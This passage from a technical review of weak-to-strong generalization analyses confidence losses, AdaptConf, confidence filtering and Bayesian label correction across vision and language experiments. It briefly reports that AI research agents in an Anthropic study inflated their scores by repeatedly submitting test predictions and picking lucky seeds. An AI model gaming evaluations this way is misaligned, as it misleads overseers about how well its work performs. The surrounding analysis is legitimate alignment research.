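Results can also conflict without differences in settings. In the second Renmin paper, the 14B student supervised by Qwen-1.8B gained 1.7 points from the confidence loss on HH-RLHF and lost 0.4 on CAI-Harmless. The models, batch size, number of training examples, number of passes, and range of mixing weights and warm-ups were the same for both datasets. A group that tested only one dataset could have concluded that the loss helps or that it hurts, depending on which dataset it used.

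## Vision models and weights that adapt to each example

The confidence loss normally gives every example the same mixing weight, even though a student may be more sure of some answers than others. *Vision Superalignment*, the first paper to adapt the loss to image models, calculates a separate weight for each image. A team from Huawei and the University of Sydney designed this version, AdaptConf, to make the student rely more on its own answer when it has reason to be confident. However, the formula as printed makes the student rely less on its own answer when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor.

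### The weight and its direction

AdaptConf keeps the two terms of the confidence loss and replaces $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta$:

$$L_{\text{AC}} = (1-\beta)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \beta\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ and $f_w$ are the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for all the classes, and $\hat f$ is the student's top class, so there is no threshold to set. The weight is

$$\beta = \frac{\exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f))}{\exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f)) + \exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f_w))}$$

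where $\hat f_w$ is the supervisor's top class. The team treats a small difference between a soft label and its hardened version as a sign of confidence, and intends $\beta$ to favor whichever answer is more likely to be right.

The formula can be simplified. Cross-entropy against a single class is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that class, and its exponential is 1 divided by that probability. If $p_{\max}$ is the student's top probability and $p_w$ is its probability for the supervisor's top class, then

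$$\beta = \frac{1/p_{\max}}{1/p_{\max} + 1/p_w} = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_{\max}}$$

Suppose the student gives its own top class a probability of $p_{\max} = 0.9$ and the supervisor's class $p_w = 0.05$. Then $\beta = 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.05$, and about 95% of the training target comes from the supervisor. Because $p_w$ can't exceed $p_{\max}$, $\beta$ is at most 0.5, which it reaches whenever the two models choose the same class. The supervisor's confidence doesn't affect $\beta$, since both probabilities come from the student.

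Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would change the weight to $p_{\max}/(p_w + p_{\max})$, which is about 0.95 in the same case. This would match the stated aim, so the printed version may contain a sign error. The table compares the two versions on a yes-or-no task with a weak label of 0.3, treating $\beta$ as fixed during each update. A positive gradient pushes the student towards "no", the supervisor's answer.

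| Student's output | Naive gradient | Confidence loss gradient (α = 0.5) | Printed β | Printed gradient | Reversed β | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.25 | −0.10 | 0.45 | −0.07 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.15 | 0.20 | +0.36 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| 0.99 | +0.69 | +0.34 | 0.01 | +0.68 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

When a very confident student disagrees with its supervisor, the printed formula corrects it almost as much as naive finetuning would, while the reversed formula barely corrects it. When the two models agree, both formulas are identical to the confidence loss with $\alpha = 0.5$. The printed formula therefore mostly reinforces answers that the supervisor already supports, which sharpens the labels but does little to protect the student from the supervisor's mistakes.

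The team also measured $\beta$ at four stages of training for one pair of models. The share of images where $\beta$ was 0.5 grew, which the team interpreted as the student aligning with its supervisor's correct classifications. But $\beta$ is 0.5 whenever the two models choose the same class, right or wrong, so a student learning its supervisor's errors would show the same trend.

A later vision paper prints a weight with the same direction. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, trained a large model to compare the visual quality of two videos. They penalize the entropy $H$ of the student's output instead of using its hardened prediction, and give this penalty a weight proportional to

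$$\frac{\exp(H/T)}{\exp(H/T) + \exp(\text{CE}/T)}$$

CE is the cross-entropy against the weak label, and $T$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 early in training. A student that confidently disagrees has a low $H$ and a high CE. If $H$ is 0.4 and CE is 3, the expression is already only about 0.005 at $T = 0.5$. Yet Cao and colleagues say the purpose is to reinforce the student's confident predictions, especially where they differ from the weak labels. Adding the loss hardly changed the correlation with human rankings on familiar kinds of video (0.858 to 0.857), but they report clear gains on unfamiliar kinds.

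### Experiments that included true labels

Most of the experiments in *Vision Superalignment* gave the student the true labels as well as the supervisor's output. They test whether a smaller model's output is useful alongside the true labels, not whether a student can outperform a supervisor that is its only source of labels. The paper's most striking claim, that its students can beat models trained on the whole dataset, comes from these experiments. No student trained on the supervisor's output alone reached the strong ceiling.

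The main comparison is with knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to match another model's output probabilities. Without true labels, distillation is the closest equivalent of naive finetuning. The team also tested 11 pairs of models with true labels included on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The confidence loss beat training on true labels alone in all 11 pairs, by up to 1.9 points, as did AdaptConf, by up to 2.1 points. Distillation beat it in 9 pairs.

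Distillation did the most harm when MobileNet-V2 supervised ResNet50, a much more accurate network. The student's accuracy fell from 80.43% to 78.64% with distillation, but rose to 80.75% with the confidence loss and 80.98% with AdaptConf. The team attributes these gains to the student's own predictions offsetting the bias of a poor supervisor. A simpler possibility is that both losses reduce the supervisor's influence, so the student learns more from the true labels.

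If true labels are available, a weak supervisor may also be useful for only part of training. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, from Princeton University, uses a weaker model early on and drops it once the student overtakes it. On ImageNet and CIFAR, students trained this way reached target accuracies in as little as about a fifth of the usual number of passes through the data.

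Few-shot experiments, in which a model must recognize new classes from a handful of examples, incidentally show what the confidence loss does when the supervisor is not weaker than the student. The student scored 65.08% without a supervisor.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Distillation | Confidence loss | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.20 | 63.43 | 65.15 | 65.38 |
| 60.63 | 65.04 | 65.59 | 65.74 |
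| 65.26 | 66.08 | 65.90 | 66.08 |
| 66.51 | 65.93 | 65.78 | 65.95 |

The confidence loss did better than distillation with the two supervisors that were worse than the student, and slightly worse with the two that were better. This is the expected pattern if the loss works by limiting what the student learns from its supervisor.

### Students that learned only from the supervisor

Seven comparisons in *Vision Superalignment* used no true labels for the student. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in parentheses, both in percent. The supervisor's accuracy on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, was calculated from the reported gain of 4.57 points.

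| Dataset and pair | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Distillation | Confidence loss | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 79.90 | 77.92 (73.6) | 78.25 (78.0) | 78.48 (81.1) |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 77.20 | 76.45 (84.4) | 76.37 (82.7) | 76.66 (88.8) |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 75.26 | 72.13 (62.8) | 72.51 (67.3) | 72.93 (72.3) |
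| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 73.32 (47.6) | 74.48 (56.2) | 74.67 (57.6) |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.90 | 78.27 (70.1) | 78.81 (80.0) | 79.04 (84.2) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 → ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.32 (61.8) | 82.38 (63.7) | 82.51 (67.8) |
| iNaturalist, weak supervisor → ViT-B | 67.42 | 75.28 | 71.57 (52.8) | 71.73 (54.8) | 71.99 (58.1) |

The confidence loss beat distillation in six of the seven comparisons, and its average gain over all seven was 0.4 points. AdaptConf beat the confidence loss in all seven, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

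Most of AdaptConf's individual leads are no larger than the standard error of the difference in accuracy, which is about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.14 on ImageNet if two students differ in correctness on a tenth of the test images. The consistency of the leads is better evidence, although the five CIFAR-100 comparisons share their test images and some of their models.

The confidence loss produced its largest gain, 1.16 points, with the MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50 pair. This pair has the widest performance gap, and its distilled student also has the biggest lead over its supervisor, so the result fits the pattern in the other groups' experiments.

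The CIFAR-100 students started with random weights, so they had no prior knowledge of the images for the weak labels to bring out. Everything they learned came from the supervisor's labels and their own architecture. Burns and colleagues had proposed the confidence loss for students that already know more than their supervisor can teach. Only the ViT-B students, which were pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs by filling in hidden parts of each picture, fit that description. For them, the confidence loss gained just 0.06 and 0.16 points on these two datasets.

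The task may also have been easier because the supervisors labeled images they had already trained on with the true labels. The CIFAR-100 experiments follow a standard distillation setup, where both models usually train on the same images. If so, the supervisors' labels were much more accurate than their test scores in the table. OpenAI's language experiments avoided this by training the supervisor on one half of the data and having it label the other half.

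AdaptConf's lead over the original loss has not replicated well elsewhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that in the EPFL team's ImageNet test, AdaptConf beat naive finetuning but scored 0.4 points below the confidence loss. On language tasks, AdaptConf mostly did worse than naive finetuning.

### Sensitivity to the mixing weight

The Huawei team also tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 for the confidence loss and temperatures from 0.1 to 8 for AdaptConf. The temperature $T$ divides a model's logits before they become probabilities, so a high value makes the probabilities more even. AdaptConf had the best average results, followed by the confidence loss and then distillation. Results for the confidence loss also varied more with $\alpha$ than AdaptConf's did with $T$, which the team took as evidence that AdaptConf is more robust.

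The two ranges aren't equivalent, however. If the temperature acts on the student's probabilities in the formula for $\beta$, then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + (p_{\max}/p_w)^{1/T}}$$

where the probabilities are those at a temperature of 1. For a student with 0.9 on its own class and 0.05 on the supervisor's, $\beta$ is close to 0 at $T = 0.1$ and about 0.41 at $T = 8$. Where the models agree, it stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Changing $T$ therefore affects only disagreements, and can't raise $\beta$ above 0.5, while changing $\alpha$ affects every image and takes the weight as high as 0.9. With the signs reversed, $\beta$ would stay between 0.5 and 1, which is still a narrower range. AdaptConf's steadier results could simply reflect the smaller changes to its weight.

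The highest values of $\alpha$ also exceed OpenAI's maximum of 0.75. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0, while the Huawei team's formula keeps it constant. A student that starts with random weights may struggle to learn the classes at all if its own guesses immediately make up 90% of the target. Poor results at that end of the range would be weak evidence about a pretrained student with a warm-up.

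### Noisy labels

In another set of experiments, the team corrupted the dataset's labels. One version replaced 20% of them at random, and the other changed 40% to a similar class, such as from truck to car. The student trained on these labels together with the output of a smaller supervisor. CIFAR-10 is a simpler, ten-class relative of CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and corruption | Supervisor | Student without supervisor | Distillation | Confidence loss | AdaptConf |
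|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 92.98 | 93.69 | 93.54 | 92.60 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 95.80 | 96.13 | 95.90 | 95.10 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 73.20 | 74.80 | 75.49 | 74.99 | 75.61 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 76.16 | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.34 | 78.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy by about a point, leaving it below its own supervisor. The two models were less than a point apart to begin with, so this looks like the slight harm OpenAI found at small gaps, but larger. On CIFAR-100, where the models were 1.6 and 2.0 points apart, the loss raised the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

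AdaptConf avoided the harm on CIFAR-10, but its scores there match those of the student without a supervisor to the hundredth of a point, which is an odd coincidence for averages over three runs. The supervisor therefore did not measurably improve accuracy.

### CLIP and the DomainNet images

A fairer test of both losses uses a pretrained student and labels that come only from the supervisor. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. Their student was CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, and treated each style as a separate task. Ordinary image classifiers served as supervisors, training on one set of images and labeling a different set for CLIP.

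Li and colleagues adapted CLIP in two ways. One trains a new linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features. The other, prompt tuning, learns a few vectors placed before each class name in CLIP's text input. They used five random seeds. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Style | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Linear: distillation | Linear: confidence loss | Linear: AdaptConf | Prompt: distillation | Prompt: confidence loss | Prompt: AdaptConf |
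|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 74.27 | 70.69 | 67.41 | 70.68 | 69.57 | 69.20 | 69.97 |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 50.84 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 33.78 | 36.03 | 20.97 | 35.96 |
| Paintings | 67.90 | 72.24 | 68.28 | 66.92 | 67.86 | 68.37 | 68.61 | 68.18 |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 49.92 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.80 | 47.34 | 43.60 | 47.42 |
| Photographs | 85.10 | 85.34 | 83.66 | 84.00 | 83.84 | 83.70 | 83.92 | 83.59 |
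| Sketches | 52.26 | 66.64 | 59.88 | 56.79 | 60.18 | 59.93 | 58.49 | 59.95 |

The confidence loss did worse than distillation on five of the six styles with a linear classifier and on four with prompt tuning. The average deficits were 7.1 and 3.4 points. It beat cross-entropy, the paper's other simple baseline, on four styles with each method. The paper's description of cross-entropy refers to one definite class per image, while distillation uses the supervisor's full probabilities, so distillation is the closer match to naive finetuning with soft labels.

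Most of the average deficit comes from infographics and quick drawings. With a linear classifier, the student's accuracy on infographics was 18.37%, below the supervisor's 31.71%, for a PGR of about −70%. Li and colleagues note that CLIP is poor at recognizing quick drawings without extra training, probably because they differ so much from its training images.

The number of classes may explain why the damage was so severe. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no task, the more accurate one is usually right, but with 345 classes both can be wrong. On infographics, the distilled student was 4 points more accurate than its supervisor but wrong on 64% of the images, and the confidence loss would have reinforced many of those mistakes. A student's lead over its supervisor is therefore a less reliable sign that the confidence loss will help here than in the language experiments. Even on sketches,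 where the distilled student led by 7.6 points, the confidence loss reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with a linear classifier.

The starting point of training probably matters too. A new linear classifier has no information about the classes, so its first hardened predictions are arbitrary. Prompt tuning starts with the class names, so it can use what CLIP already associates with them. On quick drawings, the confidence loss lowered the score by 3.7 points with prompt tuning and by 17.6 with the linear classifier.

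AdaptConf avoided the collapses. With prompt tuning, it stayed within 0.4 points of distillation on every style, scoring higher on three and lower on three. The printed formula would produce results this close to distillation because it relies mostly on the supervisor wherever the student confidently disagrees. If Li and colleagues used that formula, AdaptConf was safer on these images because it gave the student's answers less influence, not because it identified the correct ones.

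In further tests, the result varied with the task and training method. With five other supervisors on clip art, the confidence loss did worse than distillation all five times with a linear classifier and better all five times with prompt tuning. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, it did better than distillation in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, and AdaptConf beat it in all eight. The OfficeHome supervisors were 15 to 24 points below the ceiling, and the distilled students were already 9 to 14 points ahead of their supervisors and right on more than 60% of images. These conditions are much better for the confidence loss than those on infographics.

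### Overfitting to the supervisor

Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of the existing methods to overfitting, meaning that CLIP learns to reproduce the supervisor's labels and ends up with a similar accuracy. When they compared their own method with the confidence loss during training, all the students reached about 60% accuracy on the training images. On test images, the students trained with the confidence loss stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy, while those trained with the new method came close to the ceiling.

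Two models can make equally many mistakes on different images, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that a student has copied its supervisor. Measuring how often they give the same wrong answer would test this more directly. Overfitting to the supervisor can't explain the worst failures. On infographics, the supervisor was right on at least 13% of the images that the student with a linear classifier got wrong, so this student failed to learn many correct labels. It more likely relied too much on its own predictions.

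The method that Li and colleagues propose learns one vector for each class, starting from CLIP's own representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and assigns each image to the class with the most similar vector. It is trained only to match the supervisor's probabilities, with no confidence term. It averaged 64.74% over the six styles, compared with 61.07% for the next-best method, distillation with a linear classifier. On infographics it reached 46.14%, about 10 points above any other method. For CLIP, starting from its own representations of the classes helped far more than rewarding confidence during training.

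## Choosing training examples by confidence

The confidence loss trains the student on every weak label, however unsure the supervisor was. Confidence filtering removes the labels that seem least reliable before training and leaves the loss unchanged. Both methods can use a threshold, but the confidence loss applies it to the student's own prediction and keeps the example, while filtering usually applies it to the supervisor's confidence and discards the examples below it. EleutherAI's confidence-window loss also skips examples, but only those where the student is already sure.

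Filtering by confidence reduces the error rate only if the supervisor is more accurate on the examples it is more confident about. If a supervisor is right on 70% of all items but 95% of the fifth it is most confident about, keeping only that fifth cuts the error rate from 30% to 5%. If it is right on only 72% of that fifth, filtering discards four fifths of the data and cuts the error rate only to 28%.

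The remaining examples must also teach the task. A supervisor tends to be most confident on easy items, which a much stronger student may get right without training.

Filtering by confidence can help more when the weak labels are definite answers than when they are soft. With definite answers, a near-guess counts as much as a near-certainty, whereas with soft labels, ordinary cross-entropy already gives confident labels more influence. For example, if the student's output is 0.5, a soft label of 0.95 produces a gradient of −0.45, nine times as large as the −0.05 produced by a label of 0.55.

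### OpenAI's early test

Burns and colleagues tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. Selecting within each class prevents a supervisor that is more confident about "no" from filling the training set with "no" examples. The filter helped only when the weak labels were very bad, for instance about 60% accurate, and stopped helping once they were about 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles, but the experiments were preliminary and not fully tuned.

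Poor confidence estimates are an unlikely explanation, because Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. The loss of data is a more likely explanation. If a filter keeps 5% of the examples, most of the labels it discards are close to noise at 60% accuracy, but at 80% they contain a lot of correct information. Soft labels may also have made the filter redundant on the language tasks, though not in chess, where each weak label was a single move.

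Keeping only easy examples can lower accuracy, as Burns and colleagues found in a separate experiment. They trained models on true labels, kept the number of examples fixed and varied how difficult the examples were. On the language tasks, allowing harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models trained on easy ones often still did well. In chess, models finetuned on easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no finetuning, or slightly worse.

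### Confidence compared with random selection

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compared several ways of choosing weak labels, each keeping the same number. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the students were models of up to 14 billion parameters from the same two families. One filter kept the answers that the supervisor gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Another used a predictor trained to estimate whether each weak label was correct.

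The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five multiple-choice question sets, and accuracy on chess puzzles. The smallest student in each family is the same model as its supervisor.

| Student | Questions: random | Questions: confidence | Questions: predictor | Questions: true labels | Chess: random | Chess: confidence | Chess: predictor | Chess: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
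| OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
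| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the questions, choosing by confidence was hardly better than choosing at random. The average gain was 0.1 points, and no student gained more than 0.4. In chess, choosing by confidence beat choosing at random for seven of the eight students. The average gain over all eight was 2.7 points, although almost half of the combined gain came from the 4B student. The larger gain in chess fits OpenAI's finding that filtering helps most when the labels are bad, since the chess supervisors solved only 28.5% and 6.9% of the puzzles.

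Choosing training examples by confidence did little to improve accuracy in mathematics. In four pairings of Qwen3 models, the change relative to random selection ranged from −0.5 to +1.1 points. In a fifth test, Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on randomly chosen labels and 41.3% after training on confident ones. A supervisor can be highly confident in a wrong solution, and filtering by confidence then selects that error for training.

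Random selection in these tests kept as few examples as the filters did, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing better examples. It doesn't show whether a student would do even better when trained on all the weak labels, which was the alternative in OpenAI's test.

### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the learned predictor a neural trust function. It is a small network that takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer. It outperformed confidence by an average of 2.3 points on the questions, and for seven of the eight students in chess. In the Llama test, it raised accuracy to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

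Unlike the confidence loss, the predictor must be trained on true labels from a related task. For the questions, these labels came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. A predictor trained on chess was almost useless on multiple-choice questions, with a ROC AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The filter that Alibaba researchers use in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to predict which questions the student can answer also needs outside labels.

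Some of the predictor's success on the questions may come from overlap between datasets. With the Qwen supervisor, its ROC AUC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets of science questions, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the size of the MMLU training data, about 100,000 examples. But MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used it, the predictor had been trained on the right answers to many questions it later scored. On SciQ and SocialIQA, it still beat confidence, but by a smaller average margin of about 1 point.

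"Trust Functions" measures success differently from most weak-to-strong studies:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{untrained student}}$$

PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead. On the questions, the OLMo2 supervisor scored 43.1% and the untrained 7B student 65.1%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to 69.3%, compared with 73.8% for true labels. That is a recovery of 48% but a PGR of 85%, and the untrained student would already have a PGR of 72%. Recovery is stricter here because it counts only the improvement over the untrained student.

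The reference model is weaker than a usual strong ceiling, however, because it trained on only as many true labels as the filters kept. For the questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set that number, at most 2,000 per dataset, by counting how many weak labels were correct. That count requires true labels, which a user may not have, so they suggest using a small labeled sample to find a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate. With 3,000 labeled chess puzzles and a limit of 10% errors, this kept 16% of the data, within the range OpenAI had tried. The guarantee on the error rate is weak, though, because no cut-off passed once they corrected for having tested thousands.

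The chess experiments also show that a good filter does more than pick easy examples. The predictor favored easier puzzles, so the researchers built a random selection with the same mix of difficulty but without the more accurate labels of the predictor's selection. The 1.7B and 4B students each scored 2.7 points higher with this selection than with ordinary random selection, but the 8B and 14B students scored 1.0 and 2.2 points lower. Easy examples seem to become less useful as the student gets stronger, which is a problem for any filter meant for a very large gap between student and supervisor.

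### Filtering preference labels

The clearest recent success for plain confidence filtering is on human preferences between chatbot replies. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on some of the human choices in HH-RLHF and used them to label the rest. They then trained larger models on different fractions of these labels. One pair of models had 0.125 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the other had 0.5 and 7 billion. Averaged over the two pairs, training on the most confident 30% of the weak labels beat both training on all of them and training on the human choices for the same data.

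They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's reply higher than the reply from a version without preference training. They ran each experiment once, so small differences between fractions mean little.

Two features of this setup favor filtering. First, people often disagree about which reply is better, and in the second Renmin paper even the larger models matched the human choices only 66% to 71% of the time, so the weak labels are probably about as inaccurate as those OpenAI found it useful to filter. Second, Afzali and colleagues turned each weak label into a definite choice, which discards the supervisor's confidence level, and filtering restores some of that information.

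Their main method keeps every example and weights it by confidence. If the supervisor gives its preferred reply a probability $p$, the weight is

$$C = 2(p - 0.5)$$

A probability of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.4. For a student that predicts 0.5, the gradient is $0.4 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.2$, the same as with a soft label of 0.7. The two methods diverge later, because the soft label's gradient falls to zero when the student reaches 0.7, while the weighted hard label keeps moving the student toward 1. Soft labels alone may therefore provide part of the benefit of confidence weighting.

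### Anthropic's hand-tuned baselines

Confidence filtering was also one of the four methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand on chat preferences. The others were training on all the weak labels, drawing out the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

The published list does not mention the confidence loss, although one caption in the post describes the human baseline as an implementation of the original OpenAI work. Another caption calls the same point on the graph the strongest human baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, an online summary of the study's code, describes the standard weak-to-strong baseline as direct training on weak labels. If both captions are right, filtering did no better on the chat data than using every label.

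The study's AI agents later found better ways to use the supervisor's confidence. One method trained the student on the more confident half of the labels, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by training on only half the examples. It selected them partly by whether examples with similar internal representations in the student had the same weak label. It also favored moderately confident labels, near 0.11 or 0.89, on the theory that the most confident ones reflect superficial shortcuts.

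These scores are probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some picked lucky random seeds, so the test set was no longer an independent check.

### Combining weak labels with the student's prior

A third method from the agents, EM Posterior, corrects doubtful labels instead of discarding them and reached a PGR of 0.78. It first has the untrained student choose the better of two replies, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. The average preference is the prior, an estimate made before looking at the weak label. Without needing true labels, the method then estimates each weak label's reliability from the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.

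Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the student's prior for "yes" is 0.8, the weak label is "no", and labels of this kind are right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. The corrected probability of "yes" is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

If such labels were right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.31, and the method would keep the supervisor's answer. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions help re-estimate the supervisor's reliability. The method then repeats the cycle once.

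OpenAI's product loss also gives a target of 0.63 for a student output of 0.8 and a weak label of 0.3, because it applies Bayes' rule without adjusting the weak label for reliability. EM Posterior differs mainly in that it estimates how reliable each label is and starts from the student's prediction before any training on the supervisor's errors.

The method depends on that opinion being informative. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which scored well below the best result of 0.97.

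Wen and colleagues blame the base model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. With a prior of 0.5, the calculation above gives 0.3, the same as the supervisor's estimate. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, so letting it reason first might produce a more useful prior. Another of the agents' methods had a similar weakness because it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training. Anthropic reports that this method reached a PGR of 0.75 on checking mathematics but made results worse on checking code, where those predictions were much less accurate.

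## Text generation and preference training

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss for yes-or-no questions, but people mostly use language models to write text. One group has since trained a text-writing student with a version of the loss and found no clear benefit. Other seemingly related experiments either use a rough substitute for the loss or rely on the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's.

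### Why the loss does not carry over directly

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from tens of thousands. The confidence loss can still be defined, with the student's most probable token as its hardened prediction, but several of the assumptions behind the loss no longer hold.

The batch threshold depends on knowing that about half of the answers should be "yes", but nobody knows in advance how often each token should appear in good answers. Text batches are also often small. The first Renmin paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), lowered the mixing weight because of instability in batches of 16, and the text experiment described below used batches of two. The product loss, which OpenAI suggested as a candidate for generation, would avoid this problem.

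Disagreement is also less informative in text than on yes-or-no questions, because two answers can share no words and still both be right or both be wrong.

During standard training, the student predicts each token of the supervisor's answer from the tokens before it, instead of writing its own answer. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Suppose the supervisor works out 17 × 6 by writing that 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48. The student may be able to calculate that 7 × 6 is 42, but once "48" is in the text, its most confident continuation is probably 60 + 48 = 108. Reinforcing that prediction would then strengthen the supervisor's mistake.

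Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has no errors 37% of the time. At 2% per token, this falls to 13%, so a loss that slightly raises the error rate per token could greatly reduce the share of answers without errors.

Finally, the supervisor and the student may split words differently. If the supervisor splits "hello" into "he" and "llo" and the student splits it into "hel" and "lo", the supervisor's probability for "he" can't serve as a label for "hel".

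### Passing soft labels through whole words

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the vocabulary problem by using whole words as a common unit. The supervisor writes an answer, and the probability of each word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For example, if "he" has a probability of 0.45 and "llo" has 0.8, "hello" gets 0.36.

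The method then divides the word's probability $P(W)$ between the student's pieces. For two pieces, the first gets

$$\log P(s_1) = \frac{e^{-C_1}}{e^{-C_1}+e^{-C_2}}\,\log P(W)$$

and the second gets the rest. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the student's highest token probabilities at the two steps. If they are 0.5 for "hel" and 0.9 for "lo", the pieces get about 0.54 and 0.66, which still multiply to 0.36. The piece where the student is less sure gets the lower probability.

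A full soft label also needs probabilities for all the other tokens. Cui and colleagues take these from the student's output and scale them to fill the remainder, which is 0.46 for "hel". The label sets a new probability for the supervisor's token but keeps the student's relative probabilities for the others, so the student's predictions influence the labels even before the confidence loss is applied.

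### Several supervisors and a Bayesian loss

Cui and colleagues used five supervisors with about 1 billion parameters each to imitate people with differing opinions. The supervisors made different mistakes, so combining their labels could cancel some of them out.

Their Bayesian method, evidential deep learning, has the student output an amount of evidence $a_k$ for each class instead of a probability. The probability of class $k$ is $a_k/a_0$, where $a_0$ is the total evidence. Evidence of 8 for "yes" and 2 for "no" gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Evidence of 80 and 20 gives the same probability but indicates more certainty about it.

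For a label that names class $k$, the main term of the loss is

$$\log a_0 - \log a_k = -\log\frac{a_k}{a_0}$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy, so it treats the two cases identically. A second term distinguishes them by penalizing evidence for any class other than the label. If the label is "yes", the penalty before weighting is about 0.19 for 2 units of evidence for "no" and about 2.05 for 20 units. The penalty mostly affects students that contradict a label with great certainty.

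The method computes this loss for every supervisor's label, taking the supervisor's probabilities into account, and combines the results in a weighted sum. The confidence loss enters as a component:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{EDL}}(f, \text{weak labels}) + \alpha\,L_{\text{EDL}}(f, \hat f)$$

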